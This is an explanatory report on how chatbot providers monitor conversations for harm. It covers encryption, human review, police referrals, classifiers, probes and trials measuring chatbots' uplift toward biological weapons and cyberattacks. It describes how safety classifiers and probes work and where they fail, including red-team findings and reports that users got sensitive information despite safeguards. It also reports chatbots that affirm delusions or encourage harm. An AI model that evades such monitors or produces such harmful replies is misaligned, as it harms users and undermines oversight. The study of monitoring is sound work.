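# Monitoring private conversations with AI chatbots for harm: detection, delay, privacy and uplift

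## What is a private chatbot conversation, and who can read it?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers what people type or say to it. It runs on a large language model, software that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic are among the best known. People use them for help with homework, computer code and cover letters. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues point out in *Tracking Conversations* (2026) that people also talk to chatbots about their health, relationships, money and state of mind.

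A chatbot's provider is the company that runs it and processes its conversations. Providers scan conversations for signs of harm, and their staff or contractors read some of them. Providers also ban some accounts and report a few users to the police.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September 29, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The company had announced its first billion only at the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause such figures to count the same person more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If one weekly user in a million were planning to hurt someone, a made-up rate used here for illustration, that would be about 1,200 people among more than a billion who were planning nothing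 of the kind.

### Where one message goes

Take an invented message. At two in the morning a man types: "My neighbour's dog has barked all week. I could kill him."

His phone encrypts the message, scrambling the text so that only someone with the right key can read it, and sends it to the provider's servers. OpenAI describes encryption "in transit and at rest", which means that outsiders can't read the text on its way to the servers or on the disk where it is stored. This protects the man from a thief or an eavesdropper on the same wifi network, but not from the provider, whose computers have to unscramble the message before the model can answer it.

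On the server, software combines the message with other text to form what engineers call the context window. As Jazlan and colleagues describe it, the context window holds the provider's standing instructions to the model, the conversation so far, and any notes the system has kept from earlier chats, whether the user asked for them or the system inferred them. So the model may receive the line about the dog together with a note about last month's quarrel over a fence. The model then generates a reply, and the server sends it to the man's screen.

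Automated systems can score the man's message before the model answers, the reply before he sees it, or the whole conversation some time afterwards. The provider also keeps a copy. OpenAI says in its help page on consumer data that it stores this copy on its own systems and those of its service providers "in the US and around the world". Even a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, may stay on file for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

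Other companies sometimes handle the message too. Services such as OpenRouter offer many firms' models through one website and pass each message along. Chatbot websites, like most websites, also carry advertising and analytics code. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the traffic that left the browser. Seventeen of the 20 sent data to at least one outside company. This was usually the conversation's web address or identifier, which points to a chat without revealing its words. Three services (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) also sent readable pieces of both question and answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did on a page.

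The test covered only one prompt in one browser, and no phone apps. Private modes, where a chatbot had one, substantially reduced this sharing in the test. But conversations on many of these sites involve parties other than the user and the provider.

### Who at the company can read it

According to OpenAI's help page, authorized staff and contractors may read what a user has written to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the company's models. The company logs this access and limits it to people who need it. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

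Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. A user can stop this kind of review by switching off the Keep activity setting or by using temporary chats. The user cannot switch off review for safety. Even with the setting off, Google uses chats to "help protect Google, our users and the public", and human reviewers take part in this work.

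Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It lets users decide whether it can use their chats to train Claude, and it separates the chats it uses from the user's identity before anyone looks at them. But if its safety systems flag a conversation, the company may still use it to enforce its rules and improve its detection of harmful content, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

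The familiar privacy settings mostly control training and quality checks. Safety monitoring happens regardless of these settings. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" among the company's means of preventing misuse.

Under the same policy, people outside the safety team can also read conversations. If an employer provides the account, the employer's administrators can open the employee's conversations. Vendors process data on OpenAI's behalf, and public authorities can receive it under broadly worded conditions. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, but not the conversation itself.

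Most chats will never be read by a person, because chatbots have more than a billion users. OpenAI says "a limited number" of staff have access to chats, and Google says people review "a subset" of them, but users can't tell from these phrases how likely it is that someone will read a particular chat.

### What "private" means here

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) call chatbot conversations private because the user neither addresses them to a particular person nor posts them for others to read. This is a reasonable but narrow use of the word, since the conversations are hidden from other users but not from the provider.

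A public post on a social network, unlike a private chatbot conversation, is open to everybody as well as the company. Readers who find a threat in it can report it, which gives the company's moderators a great deal of free help.

Messages between friends on WhatsApp, by contrast, are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the devices of the people in the chat hold the keys. No one else can read the messages, "not even WhatsApp or Meta", as WhatsApp puts it. The company can still notice some behaviour, such as an account sending a thousand messages a minute, but it cannot scan the words. Instead, it relies on the other person in the chat to report harm. If the recipient of a threat reports the sender, WhatsApp receives the last five messages, according to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. Reporting a chat on Messenger, Meta's other messaging app, also forwards recent encrypted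 messages to the company for review, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*.

A chatbot conversation reverses this arrangement. The company can read everything, but there is no second person to take offence and no outside reader to come across the conversation. Unless the user tells somebody or shows them the screen, only the provider can notice that something is wrong. Detecting harm therefore depends heavily on what providers look for and how well they look.

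Both arrangements can exist in one app. A WhatsApp user's messages to a friend are end-to-end encrypted, but Meta receives whatever the user sends to Meta AI, the chatbot in the same app. People mistake each arrangement for the other. In 2025, for example, the digital-rights group EFF corrected a viral post which claimed that Meta's AI tools could access people's private conversations unless users turned on a particular setting.

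Chatbot conversations are difficult to encrypt in the same way because one of the two "ends" is a model on the company's own computers. Engineers at Meta (2025) wrote about the challenge of letting AI process private messages without giving the company access to them, and Stuff (2026) reported that WhatsApp has since announced an encrypted Incognito Chat with Meta AI. Most chatbot conversations still lack this kind of encryption.

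Users may compare a chatbot to a therapist, since they tell it things that they might otherwise tell one. A therapist owes them confidentiality by law and by professional rule, with narrow exceptions for serious danger, but a chatbot's provider has no such professional duty. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for their mental health, notes that the US health-privacy law HIPAA does not cover these conversations and that lawyers can subpoena them. Its participants differed widely in how much they knew about this, and those who knew more did not reliably do more to protect themselves. One participant used Claude almost exclusively for anything to do with mental health, because of ChatGPT's reputation and because, in this participant's view, Anthropic protected users' data better. The study found that even careful users like this one had only the controls that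 the companies chose to offer.

### Three kinds of harm

"Harmful conversation" covers at least three different problems, and a system built to find one of them can easily miss the others.

**Harm to others.** A user wants help to hurt someone, and the likely victim does not know that the conversation exists. The detector has to judge the user's intention from what they write. This is hard because novelists, history students and angry neighbours use many of the same words as people who intend harm, and people who intend harm do not always say so explicitly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a user may never discuss the target, the means and the timing of an attack in the chat, and that some risks show only as a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

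**Danger to the user.** The user may be the person at risk, for example someone who is thinking about suicide or developing a delusion, a fixed false belief that the chatbot may be reinforcing. The concern is the user's state of mind, even if they break no rule. A detector may recognise something a suicidal user writes, but it may miss a deluded user who writes cheerfully and at length about a great discovery.

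A ban may stop an attacker from getting help, but it does little for a person in despair. OpenAI describes referring users in distress to crisis lines, encouraging them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in some cases alerting a parent.

**Harm from the model** occurs when the user asks for nothing harmful but the model produces harmful content anyway. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by deployed chatbots, includes categories for chatbots that encourage theft or fraud, endorse violence, or bully the user. To catch this, a system must examine the model's replies, because the user's messages may be harmless, such as a question about homework.

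Whether a safety system monitors the user or the model affects which problems it can detect. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) classifies each entry in published lists of safety categories by whether it concerns the model's output or the user's state. In MinorBench, a test of how chatbots treat children, the self-harm category covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-harm. The paper correctly marks this as an output category. If a child wrote that life is not worth living and the chatbot gave a bland, polite answer, a check on the output alone would find nothing wrong.

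Harm from the model also has no natural complainant. The person who receives a harmful reply often cannot tell that it is harmful, because bad medical advice reads much like good medical advice, and a user with a delusion may be delighted to have it confirmed. Nobody else saw the reply. Providers accept complaints, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside its automated detection, but users can only report problems they have noticed. That leaves the provider, which would have to look for faults in its own product rather than for misconduct by a customer. Google's reviewers grade a subset of replies for harm, which shows that a company can do this, but it has less reason to look hard than a victim would.

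*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined dialogues that users had posted online with companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or lover. It used an OpenAI tool to score the text for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In all four categories, the first harmful turn came from the user more often than from the chatbot. The chatbots caught up only in later turns, and their scores rose above their usual level right after a user's did. Much of the chatbots' harmful output therefore seems to be a response to harmful messages from users.

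I would not lean on this too heavily as a measure of unprompted harm, though.

 Users chose which dialogues to post, and a user who did not recognise a harmful reply had no reason to post it.

The categories also overlap. A user in distress may start to threaten other people, and model output that endorses a user's delusion is a danger to that user.

### Flag, review, referral

A **classifier** is a model that scores a message or conversation for a given kind of harm. "I could kill him", from the man with the noisy neighbour, might score fairly high for violence. If the score passes a threshold set by the provider, the system attaches a **flag**, an automated mark that is only a reason to check whether the conversation breaks the rules or shows danger.

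The next step is **human review**, in which a member of staff or a contractor reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do. If the man went on to ask about earplugs and how to file a noise complaint, the reviewer might close the case. If he asked instead when someone would have to leave the house to catch the neighbour alone, the reviewer may ban the account or pass the case to a more senior investigator.

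If the danger looks serious enough, the provider may make a **referral**, a voluntary report of the user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's stated test is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The provider makes the first contact in a referral, unlike with a search warrant, where the police already suspect someone and come to the company. A referral can start a criminal investigation, while an alert to a parent mainly leads to care.

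A company can also ban a user without reporting them to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not notify the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Cheon and colleagues trace how the same words are used for different purposes as they pass from one reader to the next. The user writes them to get an answer. The detection system processes them to find risk, a reviewer reads them to reach a decision, and the police receive them, perhaps with the user's account details, to prevent harm. Prosecutors may then use them to punish. Cheon and colleagues argue that each step needs its own justification, so a good reason to warn the police is not automatically a good reason to prosecute.

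A Florida case involved nearly all of these steps. In September 2026 a woman told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats.

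## How much can a chatbot help someone do harm?

Much of what a chatbot could tell a would-be attacker is also in textbooks, journal articles and videos. Researchers therefore measure **uplift**, which is how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with other resources they already have, such as a search engine.

Suppose 100 people attempt a hard task with a search engine and five succeed. Another 100 similar people have both a search engine and a chatbot, and ten succeed. The uplift is five percentage points, or a doubling of the success rate. If five people had succeeded in each group, the uplift would be zero, however alarming the chatbot's answers looked. A screenshot of a chatbot explaining something dangerous can't establish uplift, because it doesn't show how people would have done with only a search engine.

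A trial's results depend heavily on who takes part. Novices have the most to learn, but they may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Experts need less help but can make better use of it. The trial also needs a control group that has the internet but no chatbot. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because the most able participants might otherwise all choose the chatbot.

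Researchers also have to choose the task. Participants can write a plan for experts to grade, which is quick and safe, or do real laboratory work, which takes weeks and costs far more. Another choice is whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures the help an ordinary customer would get, while a trial with them off measures the help the model could give someone who had bypassed them.

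Most of the trials so far concern biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the company's focus on it. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper equipment and services have removed some of the material obstacles to such an attack. The post describes biorisk as low in probability and high in impact.

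### The 2024 studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first trials, which was run for the research institute RAND. About 12 teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Eight teams had the internet and one of two chatbots, and four had only the internet. Experts then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

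Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, according to the extracts in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. Neither difference was close to statistically significant, with p-values of 0.87 and 0.25. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the chatbot had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if it is below 0.05.

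OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, and the graders did not know who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model did not save either group time. OpenAI also reviewed participants' searches and found that sensitive information was easier to find online than it had expected, so the control group had a strong baseline.

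The experts' larger gain could come from their expertise or from the model they used. OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, and it did not give this version to the students.

More importantly, neither trial could have detected a modest effect. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects. So the trials give fairly good evidence against a dramatic uplift from the models of 2023, but little evidence about smaller effects.

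### Anthropic's planning trials

By May 2025 the results looked different. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

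Anthropic reports that participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical failures. It published the trial in the model's system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a new model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the model's performance as "significantly greater" than that of both Google search and earlier models in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

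Anthropic then released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that check messages and replies in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. The company called this a precaution. It said only that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help someone with basic scientific training develop such a weapon, not that they would do so.

The results warrant some caution because the groups were small, the trial assessed written plans rather than actual weapons, and the company was testing its own product. The company had reasons to favor either result, since a finding of danger commits it to costly safeguards but also advertises a capable model. Comparison with other companies was hard at the time because in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

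Anthropic had also run a small trial in a real laboratory in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. If the control group already succeeds at nearly everything, a chatbot can't improve the results much. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion from so few people and helped sponsor a larger study.

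### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what seems to be that larger study. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to chatbots and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

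The staff set goals but gave no instructions. People in the chatbot group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers who judged the work did not know which group it came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic prevention non-profit, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

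Few people completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure. Four did so with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

This null result is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a chatbot cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. They calculate that with so few finishers, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

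Other measures from the same trial suggest a small benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance in the full sample (P = 0.059) but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

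After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots probably gave a modest uplift, though they may have given none, and a tripling is very unlikely. This result applies to novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked.

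In a smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a routine exercise in biotechnology. One group could consult anything online, and the other used OpenAI's o1 model. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but with so few participants that result is inconclusive.

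### Novices at a computer

The gains look much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" refers to knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. Some problems were multiple-choice questions, and others took up to 13 hours. The novices worked with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading chatbots.

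Zhang and colleagues report that the novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which means the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose by a factor of about four. "Four times more accurate" sounds the most impressive of the ways to describe this result, and it is the easiest to misread. Accuracy itself rose by roughly 12 percentage points, from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times the original rate. The novices with chatbots still got most of the answers wrong.

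The study also compared novices using chatbots with experts using the internet. Expert scores existed for four sets of problems, and the novices did better on three of them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the result does not show that a novice with a chatbot can match a virologist.

Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were evidently ignoring good answers or failing to ask for them, so a more practised user might gain more.

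### Why gains shrink at the bench

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect, while Hong and colleagues found a small, uncertain one, even though both studies used models from around the same time. Arithmetic explains part of the difference between their results.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project requires both the right plan and the practical skill to carry it out. A novice has a 20% chance of getting the plan right and a 10% chance of carrying it out. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 2%. Now a chatbot raises the first chance to 80% and leaves the second unchanged. A written test would show a gain of 60 percentage points, but success in the laboratory would rise from 2% to 8%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that is about one or two successes without the chatbot and six with it, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

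This can't be the full explanation, because the laboratory result in the example is still a fourfold increase, while Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold increase for a typical task. Something else must have reduced the benefit, and their records of what participants did suggest a few possible causes.

One explanation is that novices could not tell good advice from bad. The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), a mistake an expert might have spotted at once. Chatbot users placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but ordered the right materials at about the same rate.

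Another explanation is that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single chatbot. The control group could use YouTube too, so the study measured what chatbots added to existing resources such as YouTube.

Participants may also have used the chatbots poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the chatbots more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less, which counts against the idea that more use would have been enough.

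The need for hands-on skill may not always protect us. More than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected, and there had been signs of the same thing in Anthropic's small pilot. The obstacles differ between tasks, and a model that made fewer mistakes about materials could remove one of them.

### Results date quickly

A laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to analyse. Participants in the Boston trial got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. By the time the results were published in February 2026, better models were available. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst a leading model could do.

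Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models rapidly approached the top score on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once every new model scores close to the maximum on a test, the scores no longer distinguish them. One of the harder tests covers practical problems in virology. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this April 2026 model scored 0.574 on it, against 0.483 for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 0.221 for human experts.

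Anthropic also ran two uplift trials with Mythos Preview. In the virology trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. This comparison shows improvement between models, not uplift over a search engine. In the other trial, on catastrophic scenarios, the assessors found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

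Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds. The first is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second is whether it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as meeting the first threshold, but concedes that "it is difficult to say with full confidence" whether it does. The company concludes that the model does not meet the second. Anthropic makes the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

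For Mythos 5.1, these judgements rest on ratings by experts in several fields, who worked with the model and scored its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biologists gave a median rating of 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Reviewers reported that the model presented guesses as figures, made errors of a factor of ten or more, and produced plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. Users who knew enough to object often caught these mistakes, but others kept working from them.

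In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models on a defensive problem, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant-disease specialist from those without one. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

Participants made similar statements about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Claude. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work unaided, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

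People are not very good at estimating what would have happened without a chatbot. Over the eight weeks of the Boston trial, participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while participants with chatbots became less convinced that theirs did. The participants who tested Mythos 5.2 may well be right, since it is a far stronger model, but their estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who tried the task without it.

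Outside critics agree with Anthropic's decision on novel weapons but also question how it was made. Mowshowitz argues that such decisions ultimately come down to "vibes", and asks what score would have changed the answer. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. The review also found no sign that any third party had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. Anthropic has worked with government testers in the United States and Britain on earlier models, so it could arrange such an assessment.

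The emphasis on novices may also be misplaced. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Trained people can catch a model's errors and already have laboratory skills. The Boston trial excluded them, so it can't be used to estimate how much they gain from a model.

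### Cyberattacks

In biology, the main worry is that a chatbot might let someone cause harm they otherwise couldn't. In computer crime, many people can already cause harm, and a chatbot may simply let them cause more of it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

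A chatbot can provide uplift without teaching a criminal any new technique. If an attack works on one company in a thousand and AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the same budget pays for ten times as many attempts and yields about ten times as many victims. A trial that tested only whether the criminal could break into a given company would not detect this uplift.

The agency's finding, though, comes from observing attacks rather than from a trial. Nobody knows how many of the attackers would have gone ahead with older tools, or how many attacks went unnoticed. The report supports the claim that AI has made familiar attacks easier to carry out, but it doesn't measure how much easier.

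Tests by developers show that the strongest models can do more than this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in software and combined them into working attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's rating of the model means that, with suitable tools and access, it can do this against many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The idea of uplift fits such cases poorly, because the model carries out most of the attack and the person's skill hardly matters.

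These tests and the British finding are compatible, because the tests showed what a model can do in a developer's hands, while the agency described what criminals do with the models they can get. Those attackers mostly paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, whereas OpenAI has put stronger safeguards around Astra's abilities. The gap between what models can do in tests and what criminals do with them may not last.

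### Violence by individuals

A person who wants to attack others with a weapon they already own needs little technical knowledge. A chatbot can therefore give them less of the kind of uplift that the biology trials measure, although it could still help with planning or strengthen their resolve.

The published tests mostly measure whether the chatbot goes along with the request, which is simpler than measuring how much it helps someone do harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, some from real use and some from testers who play people with bad intentions. The reported improvement includes requests for help planning a violent attack and cases where the danger shows only in the wider context.

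This is useful to know, but it measures compliance rather than uplift. A chatbot might answer every question from a pretend attacker with information they could have found in a minute, while another might refuse 99 requests and give real help with the hundredth. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare plans made with and without the chatbot, as RAND did for biology.

Court records offer a different kind of evidence, because they can include chat logs showing what a person asked, what the chatbot replied and when. Investigators can compare a log with the person's purchases and movements, and may find that the person asked a question and acted on the answer the next day. That would be good evidence that the person used the chatbot, and maybe of intent.

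A single case is poor evidence that a chatbot caused harm, because we don't know what the same person would have done without it and there is no control group for comparison. This is true even of a case as grave as the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Courts do rule on causation in single cases, often by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. But they weigh the evidence about one event, and their verdicts can't be added up to show how often chatbots cause harm.

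Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they start from an attack, a threat or an arrest. People who asked a chatbot similar questions and then did nothing leave no court record, and neither do people whom a chatbot talked out of causing harm. Early filings contain unproven allegations, and each side quotes the messages that support its case.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether a chatbot could help. In the Florida case, the charge of making written threats concerns what the woman wrote, regardless of whether Claude's replies would have been useful to her.

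### Suicide and delusion

Uplift, which measures how much closer a chatbot brings someone to a goal, is the wrong measure for harm to the user. Someone in a suicidal crisis is not usually held back by a lack of information, so a chatbot is not safe for them just because a search engine offers the same facts. Its safety depends on whether it encourages suicide, agrees that things are hopeless, or keeps them talking when it should point them towards help.

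Delusion fits even less well, since there is no task to complete. A man can believe, with or without a chatbot, that he has made a world-changing discovery. The harm comes from a chatbot that agrees with him at any hour and for as long as he wants to discuss it, which strengthens his belief and leads him to give less weight to other people's doubts.

The comparison also has to change. Someone looking up a fact would naturally use a search engine instead, but a person in despair might have called a friend or a crisis line, or talked to nobody. A bland reply to a child in despair provides no uplift, but it is still a serious failure if a friend would have recognized the warning and acted.

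Researchers can ask volunteers to draft a harmful plan on paper and then lock it away, but they can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage them. They can test how models respond to invented users in distress, and providers do this. For instance, the Anthropic card for Opus 5.5 reports mental health results separately from its weapons assessment, and describes those results as comparable to the previous Opus model's. Researchers can use such tests to count encouraging replies and missed warnings, but they have to follow actual users over time to learn what happens to a real person over weeks of conversation.

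## How do automated systems find harmful conversations, and how often are they wrong?

No provider could pay people to read the conversations of a billion users, so software scans them first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and "other automated systems" that it does not describe. These tools differ in cost and in what they can find. All of them make mistakes, and because serious harm is rare, even a tool with a very low error rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

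### Lists of known material

**Hash matching** finds copies of images already identified as child sexual abuse material. When a user uploads a picture, software converts it into a hash, a short code that identifies the image, and looks for that code in a database of hashes of known images. Because the database contains hashes rather than pictures, a provider can search for the material without keeping a collection of it.

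A match is strong evidence, because two unrelated pictures rarely produce the same code. But new photographs and new AI-generated images are not in the database, so a provider needs a classifier that analyses what a picture shows to find them. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions one called Safer, from the child-protection organisation Thorn.

A **blocklist** is a list of words, web addresses or other items that a provider wants to catch. Software checks the user's text against the list and reports any matches. OpenAI gets some of its lists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. Blocklists work well for web addresses that have no innocent use, but badly for ordinary words. A list containing "kill" would catch the man who wrote that he could kill his neighbour over a barking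 dog, but also a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process. It would miss any threat that uses other words.

### Classifiers

A classifier can flag harmful text that doesn't match any entry on a list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a set of written rules, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from the labelled examples alone, without being given the rules. Classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but the provider has to retrain them when it changes its rules, and they may do poorly on harmful text unlike their training examples.

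How well a classifier works depends a lot on which text it is given. An input classifier scores the user's message, so it can stop a request before the model answers, but it can't take the answer into account. An output classifier scores the model's reply, which may be hard to judge without the user's message. For example, "Yes, that should be enough" could answer a question about flour or about poison.

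*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer to this problem, an "exchange classifier" that scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it, and repeats the check as the model writes. Anthropic trains these classifiers to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It hired testers to try to get such help. Per attempt, they found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often as in an earlier design that scored inputs and outputs separately, but the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

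A classifier called a **probe** needs much less computation because it uses numbers the language model has already calculated instead of reading the text. The model produces long lists of these numbers, called activations, as it works out its next word. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score for harm. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

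During training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to trigger it. Even so, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A provider also has to train a new probe for every new model, because activations differ between models.

### Models that read the rules

A reasoning model can apply a written policy directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a policy and a piece of text and produce a decision with an explanation. The provider can change the rules by editing the policy, which is useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has thousands of examples of it yet.

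OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI says this safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some recent launches.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model applied several policies to the same text, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The two open models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Under this rule, even a model that is usually right on each policy can score low. A hypothetical model that was right 94% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 54% of the time, if its errors were independent.

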